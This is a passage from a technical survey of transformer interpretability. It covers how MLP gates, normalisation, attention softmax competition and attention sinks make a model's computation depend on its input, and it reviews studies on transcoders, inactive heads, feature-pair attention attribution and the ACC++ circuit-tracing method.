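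They also tested the cause by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually reducing the negative part of its gates to zero. The average cosine between adjacent layers' contributions rose from $-0.18$ to $+0.02$, while the same training with unchanged gates left it at $-0.17$. The altered model was somewhat worse at predicting text, with a loss of 2.89 nats per token against 2.72, so the small negative values are probably useful, or at least the model had come to rely on them.

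### Normalisation rescales every reading

The normalisation before each component also depends on the input. Many current models use RMSNorm, which replaces $x$ with

$$\sqrt d\;\frac{\gamma \odot x}{\|x\|},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries, $\gamma$ is a list of learned gains and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If a feature has strength $a$ along direction $f$, its contribution to a neuron's input is

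$$a\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\; w_{in}\cdot(\gamma\odot f).$$

Normalization multiplies the stream $x$ by $\sqrt d/\|x\|$, so a feature's contribution to a neuron's input depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of $-2$ and a weight of 1 on a feature of strength 3, with the gains already included. If $\|x\| = \sqrt d$, the neuron's input is $3-2 = 1$, and it writes to the stream. If we then triple $\|x\|$ by adding features that are perpendicular to the stream and that the neuron cannot read, the first feature's contribution falls to 1. The input becomes $1-2 = -1$, and the neuron writes nothing.

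Normalisation cannot open or close the gate of a gated neuron without biases, because it multiplies both of the neuron's readings by the same positive number. But it shrinks the activation more than it shrinks either reading. With $g = 2$ and $u = 1$, the activation is 1.76. If the stream becomes three times as long, the readings fall to 0.67 and 0.33, and the activation falls to 0.15.

Altering a single feature rarely changes the stream's length this much. A perpendicular addition one tenth as long as the stream reduces every other reading by only about 0.5%, so it is often reasonable to treat the scale as constant for a given input. The scale matters more across layers, because the stream tends to grow as components add to it, and a feature that an early layer wrote once then contributes less to the readings of later layers.

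### How much of a layer is active

How much gating matters in practice depends on how often neurons switch off. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, measured this in OPT, a family of ReLU models with up to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code, court documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never activated. The layers with many such neurons were all in the first half of the network.

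On that text, a silent neuron passes on no information, whatever its weights. But it might respond to something too rare to have appeared there, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. If a neuron fires on one token in 100 million, it has about an 82% chance of staying silent throughout a sample of 20 million tokens, assuming that its activations are independent. Many of the active neurons in the early layers were also highly selective. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons responded almost exclusively to a few tokens, usually variants of one word.

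Sometimes the weights alone show that a neuron is inactive. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that, in one MLP input matrix, many rows had a norm less than a thousandth of the average. A neuron with input weights that small receives almost no signal from any input. A neuron with ordinary weights can also be inactive, but detecting that requires running the network on data.

Current gated models almost never produce exact zeros, so researchers measure how many activations they can remove without much harm. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. For each token, they kept the largest activations and set the rest to zero. They defined a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it retained at least 99% of its original accuracy. Critical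 sparsity was generally higher for neuron activations than for the stream entries a layer takes as input, and it tended to rise with model size.

Critical sparsity also varied between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes text by gradually filling in masked words, it ranged from 51% on one set of questions to 83% on another, using the more permissive of two methods for choosing what to remove. A neuron that contributes little on one task may therefore matter on another.

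Removing activations can change a model's output even when its accuracy stays high. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan zeroed the smaller half of gate activations in their ten models, the models still worked, but their loss rose by 0.06 to 0.35 nats. Setting every closed gate to zero broke the models, but so did removing a comparable amount from open gates. This test therefore shows that the combined effect of closed gates is too large to ignore, but not that closed gates are especially important.

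Gates also depend on the previous layer's output. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's contribution from an MLP's input, 9% to 13% of the gates switched between open and closed. These neurons accounted for only 3.4% to 6.0% of the total activation, so most of the switches involved gates near zero. Still, changing an earlier layer's output affects both the values that a later layer receives and which of its neurons pass them on.

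Many large models add another kind of gating by dividing an MLP layer into separate networks called experts and sending each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token. The weights of the other 120 have no effect on the layer's output for that token.

### Separating activations from weights

Researchers can make an MLP layer easier to analyse by replacing it with a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when the feature activates, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation $z_i(x)$.

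Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer then splits into two factors:

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}.$$

In a ReLU MLP, the connection from a feature $f$ before the layer to a feature read by $e_j$ after it is $e_j^\top W_{out}D(x)W_{in}f$. Because the input-dependent matrix $D(x)$ sits between the two weight matrices, this connection can't be split into an input-dependent factor and a fixed one. A transcoder allows the split by moving the nonlinearity into the activation $z_i(x)$. The connection between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder is then a product of two vectors that don't depend on the input.

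The fixed term $d_i\cdot e_j$ is the strength and sign of the connection whenever feature $i$ is active. Unlike an experiment on a single prompt, it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose, to use an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, that an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would activate it too, but a researcher can look for such alternatives among the fixed terms.

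However, the weights alone don't show which connections matter on a given input, because that also depends on the activations. Suppose features A and B both connect to a later feature, with fixed terms of 0.8 and 0.2. A's fixed term is four times as large, but on an input where A is inactive and B has an activation of 10, A contributes nothing and B contributes 2.

The product of both factors is only one contribution to the later feature's input, so it does not establish that the later feature uses the earlier one. If the later feature has a bias of $-3$ and its only input is B's contribution of 2, it stays off with or without B. Normalisation also complicates the fixed term. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) describes a later version of the formula that inserts a matrix between $d_i$ and $e_j$ to account for normalisation and attention, holding both at their values on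 the current input. This gives more reliable attributions but makes the middle term depend on the input.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how useful these factors are in a set of blind case studies. In one, they tried to infer what activates feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small without seeing any of the text. They chose a prompt on which the feature was strongly active and traced its largest contributions back to earlier features. From the weights, they found that those earlier features respond to semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames, so they guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, the strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They could interpret each earlier feature from the weights, but they needed the activations to identify the relevant ones.

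These results describe the transcoder, and the model itself may work differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how an MLP layer and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices of responses had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of that agreement came from transcoder features that closely matched individual neurons in the original layer. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05, and they were less likely than the matching ones to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

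A transcoder can approximate a layer's outputs well but respond differently to changes, in which case a connection found in its weights may have no close counterpart in the model. The comparison covers only small changes, so it doesn't show how the transcoder would perform under full replacements. Transcoders also pick out some concepts that neurons do not. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

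### Describing features from their weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues used the fixed terms to build WeightLens, an automatic method that describes a transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it. First, it multiplies the feature's encoder vector by every token's initial vector and keeps the tokens with unusually high scores. It then looks for unusually strong connections from features in earlier layers and adds the tokens that describe those features. WeightLens needs no dataset, but its last step runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards the tokens that don't activate the feature.

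The final check matters because strong connections are often misleading. For example, one feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "all". The tokens that score highest against its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But a layer 18 feature that does respond to "all" also connects very strongly to it, and that connection was among the largest contributors when the researchers traced the layer 20 feature on a real prompt.

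The check can also discard a connection that matters. A feature in layer 3 responds to plotting commands in Python code and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens drops the word "plots" because it does not activate the layer 3 feature on its own. The connection is plausible, but the feature probably also depends on the surrounding code, which testing single words cannot establish.

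WeightLens found descriptions that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It worked best in early layers, where many features respond to particular words, and worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where features depend more on context. GPT-2 had no such dip in its middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the dip comes from the way newer models encode position, but those models differ from GPT-2 in many other ways.

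CircuitLens is a method for analyzing features that depend on context. It starts from text on which a feature activates and measures how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head. It hides the tokens that contributed little, then groups the examples by the heads and earlier features responsible for the activation. A language model then describes each group. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature activated on various words with no obvious theme. CircuitLens showed that the important tokens were words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", and that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

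The researchers compared both methods with MaxAct*, in which a language model describes a feature based on the examples that activate it most strongly. Another language model helped score the results. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the description activates the feature, responsiveness measures whether the feature activates more on matching text than on other text, and purity measures whether it activates only on matching text. The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. MaxAct* scored differently in the two comparisons, so scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

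| Comparison | Method | Text used | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | WeightLens | None | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WeightLens | MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens with WeightLens | 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
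| CircuitLens | MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

WeightLens gave clearer descriptions than MaxAct* without using any text, which is a success for analysis based mainly on weights. But its descriptions had lower purity, meaning that the features also activated on things the descriptions left out. One would expect this if WeightLens finds words that activate a feature but misses the contexts that activate it. The purity gap was widest in layer 10, where WeightLens scored 0.29 and MaxAct* scored 0.55.

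All the methods did badly on a fourth measure, faithfulness, which tests whether changing a feature's activation changes the model's output as the description predicts. None scored above 0.15 in any layer, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute partly to redundancy in the model. The higher scores in the table therefore concern what activates a feature and are not evidence that the model uses it.

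## Attention: how the rest of the text decides what a head reads

In an attention head, the softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in view. The weights show how high a given token would score and what the head would copy from it, but how much the head copies also depends on which other tokens are in view.

### From scores to shares

When a head attends from position $t$, the softmax turns the scores $s_j = x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$ into shares of attention,

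$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

and the head copies from each token in proportion to its share. (In models that write text from left to right, tokens cannot attend to later tokens.)

Suppose the head can attend to two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The first token's share of the attention, $A_1$, is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. If a third token with a score of 6 joins them, it gets 98% of the attention, and $A_1$ falls to 1.8%. The first token still scores 2, and the head would still copy the same thing from it. But moving the first token's stream by $\delta$ along a feature direction $f$ changes the copied information by $A_1\,\delta\,W_{OV}f$, which is now 49 times smaller.

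Many low-scoring tokens can reduce another token's share of the attention as much as one high-scoring token can. A token that scores 2 gets 7% of the attention when 100 other tokens score 0, and 0.7% when 1,000 do.

Attention shares depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same shares as scores of 2 and 0, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor. A large score does not mean strong attention unless the other scores are lower. Elhage and colleagues noted that scores are also not comparable between different attending tokens, and that there is no obviously right way to normalise them.

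Information in a token can also affect the head by changing the token's score. If $v_k = W_{OV}\,x_k$ is what the head would copy from token $k$, and $o$ is what it currently writes, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k} = A_k\,(v_k - o).$$

A small change in a token's score therefore does almost nothing if the token gets hardly any attention. The same is true if the token already gets nearly all of it, because $o$ is then close to $v_k$. In between, the score matters most when the head would copy something different from this token than from the others. A large change can still matter at either extreme, since it can raise the token's score above the others' or drop it below them.

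How much a feature at a given position affects a head's attention also depends on the attending token. Moving $x_k$ by $\delta$ along $f$ changes the score by $\delta\,x_t^\top W_{QK}f$, which can be large for one attending token and zero for another.

Researchers often avoid these complications by holding attention fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model once to record every head's attention, then running it again using the recorded values. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, which is much easier to analyse. But this method doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

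### Three-token patterns in one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues made an unusually strong case for reading a transformer from its weights. They studied models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, where each head reads only the tokens' initial vectors. Anyone with the weights can then work out the score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Leaving out information about position, if the current token is $b$ and the token at position $j$ is $a_j$, the logit for a next token $c$ is

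$$B_{cb} + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_j\,V^h_{c\,a_j}.$$

The table $B$ gives the effect of the current token by itself on each possible next token, and the table $V^h$ gives the effect of a given token when head $h$ attends fully to it. A third table holds the scores from which the softmax computes $A^h_j$. All three tables are products of weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues combined the entries into "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token $a$ and a current token $b$ make a next token $c$ more likely.

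The largest entries were often easy to recognise. For example, if "Israel" occurs earlier and the current token is "K", the model raises the probability of "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Most heads seemed to be copying. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of $V^h$, 10 of the 12 heads in one model tended to raise the predicted probability of the tokens they attended to.

The tables also explained some odd mistakes. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which token is attending. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by inspecting the weights, and needed only their knowledge of English to recognise them as errors.

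They concluded that these models held no more algorithmic mystery, although with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens each table has 2.5 billion entries. They noted in a footnote that the attention to one token technically depends on all the other tokens.

This dependence can affect what a model is able to represent. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) credits Buck Shlegeris with the argument that a one-layer attention-only transformer can represent more than such patterns. A counterexample needs only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the fourth character from the first three. The answer is T for A with C or B with D, and F for the other two combinations. This is the XOR function, which depends on whether two inputs match.

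No sum of skip-trigrams can do this, even if the patterns take account of position. Let the first character add $p_A$ or $p_B$ to the logit of T minus the logit of F, let the second add $q_C$ or $q_D$, and let $r$ be the contribution of Q. The two strings that end in T require

$$p_A + q_C + r > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p_B + q_D + r > 0,$$

so $p_A + p_B + q_C + q_D + 2r$ must be positive. The two strings that end in F require $p_A + q_D + r$ and $p_B + q_C + r$ to be negative, so the same total must be negative.

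A one-layer model with two heads can solve the problem. The table gives the score each head assigns to each character when attending from Q, and what the head writes if it attends to that character. The exact scores don't matter as long as the gaps between them are large.

| Character | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-10$ | Nothing | 10 | Nothing |
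| B | 10 | Nothing | $-10$ | Nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | $-10$ | Nothing | $-10$ | Nothing |

If the string starts with A, head 1 gives over 99.9% of its attention to the second character, because A and Q both score far below it. Head 1 writes T if that character is C and F if it is D. Head 2 attends almost entirely to A and writes nothing. If the string starts with B, the heads swap roles.

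| String so far | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 writes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | T | A | Nothing | T |
| ADQ | D | F | A | Nothing | F |
| BCQ | B | Nothing | C | F | F |
| BDQ | B | Nothing | D | T | T |

Reading this model as a list of separate skip-trigrams would be misleading. C followed by Q favours T in head 1 and favours F with the same score in head 2, so the two patterns cancel. The patterns for D also cancel, and neither head writes anything for A or B. The first character determines which head passes on the second, but a reader of the list would conclude that the first character is irrelevant and that the model can't predict the last one.

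One of Elhage's co-authors accepted the example but saw it as competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to protein binding. Two proteins have a certain affinity for each other, but a third with a higher affinity can block them from binding. It is still correct to say that proteins have binding affinities, but anyone using a table of affinities has to remember that they interact. On this view, the scores in a head's table are also real properties of the head, and they affect one another through the softmax.

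The reply is right about the mechanism. Anyone who has all ten scores in the XOR model and accounts for the softmax can predict its output for every string. But this means that a single entry can't be understood by itself. Whether a pattern affects the output depends on which competing tokens are present, and the weights don't contain that information. In a language model, the competing tokens can be any of thousands of earlier tokens. Informal tests on trained one-layer language models suggested that skip-trigrams describe them only fairly well, so competition seems to matter in practice too.

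Adhikari's experiment shows how a trained model can divide work between two heads. The models learned a simplified version of the name-completion task, using six names. Each sequence had two different names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model had to produce the name that wasn't repeated. Neither model had MLPs or normalisation. A one-layer model with one head gave both names a probability of about 50%, while one with two heads was always right.

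One head in the successful model attended about equally to the first two names, whatever they were, and its output favoured both. The other head attended to the repeat and to whichever earlier name differed from it. Its output favoured the right name over the wrong one, roughly cancelling the first head's effect on the wrong name.

Adhikari's claim that skip-grams can't solve this task holds only for patterns that ignore position. A sum that adds 1 for a name in either of the first two places and subtracts 1 for a name in the third always gives the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a head whose attention changes with the names, but not that the task requires one. Adhikari also trained and tested the model on the same 60 sequences, the only ones the task allows.

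In deeper models, even a complete table of scores for pairs of tokens is not enough to determine what a head reads. After the first layer, the stream at a position contains information from earlier text, so the same pair of words can have different scores in different passages.

### Heads that idle

Because attention has to sum to one, a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. In many models it attends to the first token in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. This token is often just a marker for the start of the text, and heads that attend to it heavily usually copy very little from it.

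*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studied this behaviour in a small model, with one head and one MLP layer, trained on sequences of characters. The next character usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), it was a copy of the character before the trigger. The head attended to the previous character when the current one was a trigger. Otherwise it attended to the start marker and added almost nothing to the stream. Deleting the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected.

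Guo and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests why attention sinks form. If a head copies little from the start marker, training can avoid harmful additions to the stream by increasing the head's attention to the marker. That extra attention makes whatever the head still copies from the marker more harmful, so training reduces the copying further. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which doesn't force attention to sum to one, the model learned the same task without forming a sink.

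Guo and colleagues found a similar switch in Llama 2-7B, a language model from Meta. Head 25 in layer 16 attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but had little effect on its predictions of Wikipedia text. Someone who tested the head only on Wikipedia could conclude that the model doesn't use it. They reported that many other heads also depend on context, and that they chose this one because its conditions were easy to interpret.

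Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, showed that a sink works like the gates in MLP layers. If the head copies nothing from the sink, its output is

$$(1 - A_{sink})\sum_{j\neq sink}\tilde A_j\,W_{OV}\,x_j,$$

where $\tilde A_j$ are the shares that the other tokens would have if the sink were absent. The factor $1 - A_{sink}$ scales the whole output. Suppose the sink scores 5 and two other tokens score 2 and 0. The factor is then 0.05, and the head is almost silent. If a token that scores 8 appears, the factor rises to 0.95. That token also takes nearly all the attention, so opening the gate doesn't make the head read the first two tokens any better.

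Some newer models have separate parts that let a head add little to the output. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a learned constant in the softmax's denominator, which absorbs attention without copying anything. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate that it computes from the residual stream at the current token.

Experiments with such gates provide good evidence that sinks make a head's output depend on context. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks disappeared when each head had its own gate that responded to the current stream, but remained when the gate was constant or responded only to the token's position or initial vector. If a sink just turned certain heads down permanently, a constant gate for each head should have been able to replace it. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues had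 earlier found that giving each head a separate gate that responded to the current token cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, while one gate shared by all heads cut it only to 30.1%.

Heavy attention to the first token, known as an attention sink, can help a model even though the head copies little from that token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. In the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than deleting the head, presumably because it made the head copy irrelevant information. The study also sorted the attention that didn't go to sinks into types of operation. In the median head, the most common type accounted for less than a quarter of that attention, so a label such as "copying head" may leave out most of what a head does.

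The first token can carry information, however. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, cites an analysis that found structured, global information in the sink. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation can attract a lot of attention while carrying information about the preceding text. A head that attends to such a token may be using that information, so a high share of attention doesn't prove that the head is idle.

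### How many heads are inactive

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some used attention to the first token, while others used the size of a head's output or of the vectors it could copy. For each input, the researchers set the outputs of heads that looked inactive to zero, and they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

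On average, they could remove 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The share ranged from about 6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to about 21% in a version of OLMo 2. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they chose the best measure for each model on the same exam.

Searching for inactive heads by their attention to the first token found less than 5% on average. In the base OLMo 2 model it found 0.4%, compared with 8% for the best measure. The most reliable sign of inactivity was a small output relative to other heads in the same layer. This makes sense because a head can spread its attention over several tokens and still copy almost nothing from any of them, or attend mostly to the first token and still copy something useful from the others. So even attention patterns, which are activations rather than weights, are a poor guide to a head's contribution unless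 combined with what the head copies.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the 12% of heads separately for each input, so the result doesn't mean that someone could permanently delete 12% of a model's heads. As with MLP activations, stable accuracy doesn't rule out changes in the logits.

It is less clear how much the set of active heads varies. Fu and colleagues measured each head's average $1 - A_{sink}$ in 2-billion-parameter models they had trained. A small group of heads was much more active than the rest, and the group was nearly the same across datasets. This is evidence that the Llama head that switches between code and prose is not typical. But an average over a dataset can hide a lot of switching. A head that is active on one token in ten has the same average on two datasets even if those tokens are names in one and brackets in the other.

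Fu and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for relying on the same few heads. The work then spread more evenly across heads, the active heads varied more between datasets, and average benchmark scores rose by 0.15 to 1.4 points. Training therefore partly determines how much a head's activity depends on the text.

### Attributing scores to pairs of features

To explain why a head attended to a token, researchers can break its score down into contributions from features. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $z_i$ at the attending token, while feature $j$ has direction $d_j$ and activation $z'_j$ at the token being attended to. Multiplying out the score gives

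$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i\,z'_j\,(d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j) + \text{other terms},$$

where the other terms involve biases and whatever the features fail to capture. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the part in brackets as a potential that the weights fix. Like the fixed term between two transcoder features, it covers inputs that nobody has tried. But it takes effect only if both features are active, one at each position. With a fixed term of 0.5 and activations of 4 and 3, the pair adds 6 to the score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing.

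Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Their earlier method held attention fixed, so its explanations were sometimes useless. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The earlier method showed that information about "Sally" travelled from the first mention to the output, but not why the model attended to that word.

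The new method traced the attention to matches between features for names in general and matches between features for names of aunts and uncles. To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from "Sally", but only where they affected the scores of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads could still have copied the name, since the rest of the information at that position was unchanged.

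In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the final "Mary" matched a feature for the word after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The two matches contributed separately, with little interaction between "Mary" and the aunt-and-uncle features. A head can therefore attend to the same token for several independent reasons, and the weights alone don't show which apply to a particular text.

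The method also helped explain how a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Some heads attended to the right option because features there marked it as a correct answer. Part of this attention came from a bias on the attending side and so did not depend on the current token. The attention became stronger when the text required a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one shifted the model's answer.

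Asking a model whether the colour of a banana is yellow shows how context changes what heads read. The model answers "Yes", but if "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". The colour named comes after "banana", so the stream at "banana" is identical in both versions, but different heads attend to it. With "yellow", the features for the colour and the fruit raise the scores of what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, which pass on a signal that the statement is plausible. With "red", the features raise the scores of discordance heads, which signal that it is implausible.

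Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, only where it affected the attention of these heads, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check sums such as $18 + 5 = 23$. The researchers concluded that the heads check directly whether the two items in the question fit together. They had expected the model to recall the right colour, or calculate the right total, and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

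The weights alone provide part of this explanation. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads, which fits with the first group detecting matches and the second detecting mismatches. But Kamath and colleagues first identified the heads by tracing particular prompts, and they needed the activations to find which features the heads compared.

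Explaining a position's score doesn't fully explain the attention it gets, because after the softmax that attention also depends on the scores at other positions. If a feature at the attending token adds 3 to every score, it will look important in each score's breakdown but have no effect on attention. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, but they acknowledge that finding which competing positions matter still takes manual inspection.

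### Tracing signals on a single prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, built competition into their method, which they call ACC++. It starts with a head that attends from one token to another, and looks for the earlier contributions that caused this attention. Like the analysis of composition scores by singular component, it uses the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, here the QK matrix:

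$$s_j = \sum_k (x_t\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

The directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strengths $\sigma_k$ come from the weights. Franco and colleagues then run the model once on the prompt and split the stream at each token into the outputs of all earlier components. Each component's output along each direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components, counting the token's initial vector as one, and 64 directions, which gives about 7,500 candidates on the attending side alone.

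ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention share, using an average of gradients along a path instead of the gradient at one point. It then removes them in order, recalculating the softmax each time, until the share falls below a threshold. ACC++ reports the removed candidates as signals. Because the method measures shares, a signal that raises all scores equally counts as having no effect. Repeating the procedure for the heads that sent the signals produces a circuit for that prompt, with the signals as its connections.

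The method also works for models that rotate queries and keys according to position. This rotation had made it hard to define a single QK matrix, so Franco and colleagues apply it to the tokens' vectors instead, and each head keeps one matrix for all positions.

The table compares ACC++ with the team's earlier method on the name-completion task. A component can appear as several nodes if it acts at several positions. The last column gives the share of signals that the researchers counted as interpretable.

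| Model | Nodes, earlier method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, earlier method | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The earlier method replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, which Franco and colleagues say introduced spurious components. Unlike that method, ACC++ also pairs each component with a specific direction, so the change in how it handles the softmax may not explain the whole reduction. Most signals in the new circuits use only one direction.

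A signal counted as interpretable if a language model could describe it from the text on which it was strongest, and a language model acting as judge accepted that description more often for such text than for random text. The figures cover 13,000 to 22,000 signals per model. A description that passes this test is better than nothing but may not be accurate. The judge's median accuracy ranged from 60% in Gemma to 70% in GPT-2, compared with 76% reported elsewhere for sparse autoencoder features.

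Singular directions are good candidates partly because training seems to align them with features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few of these directions could account for a toy model's attention, but only when the input contained a pair of features that the head had learned to match. On other inputs, the contributions were spread over many directions. Because the weights give the same directions in both cases, one needs the input to tell whether a few of them dominate.

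Franco and colleagues then compared circuits across versions of the name-completion task, using 15 wordings and varying the order of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the right answer was the first or the second name, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording.

Mover head 9.9, which copies the answer in GPT-2 small, appeared in both groups but received very different signals. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. Inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", and the mover head attended to "Kelly". When the answer was the first name, that signal couldn't identify it, and the mover head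 relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

This fits with Merullo and colleagues' finding that changing the strength of one component could switch the mover head's attention between the first name and the second. It also shows why knowing a head's job isn't enough to know what information it reads. Head 9.9 copies the right name with the same weights in both cases, but different information causes it to attend there.

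Circuits also varied with the language of the prompt. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared many components. They grouped first by name order and then by language, so some signals were shared and others were specific to a language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance on the language family tree. But four languages give only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

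ACC++ gives better evidence about what heads read than about what the model uses. By construction, removing the reported signals stops a head from attending to a token, but other heads may make up for the loss. In separate tests on the name-completion task, however, removing some of the signals often affected the model's performance, even though it barely changed the stream. ACC++ also does not trace signals back through MLP layers, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal that drew a head's attention, but not which earlier information led the MLP to write it.

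## Superposition: why strong connections between features can go unused

The fixed number that connects two transcoder features can be large even when the features are unrelated. This happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

### Why features share dimensions

GPT-2 small's residual stream can hold at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular, since two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.036. For any given small limit on the overlap between each pair, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

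*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. The networks were trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A purely linear network kept only the most important features, one per dimension. A network with a ReLU on its output did the same when features were always active, but kept extra features when each was rarely active.

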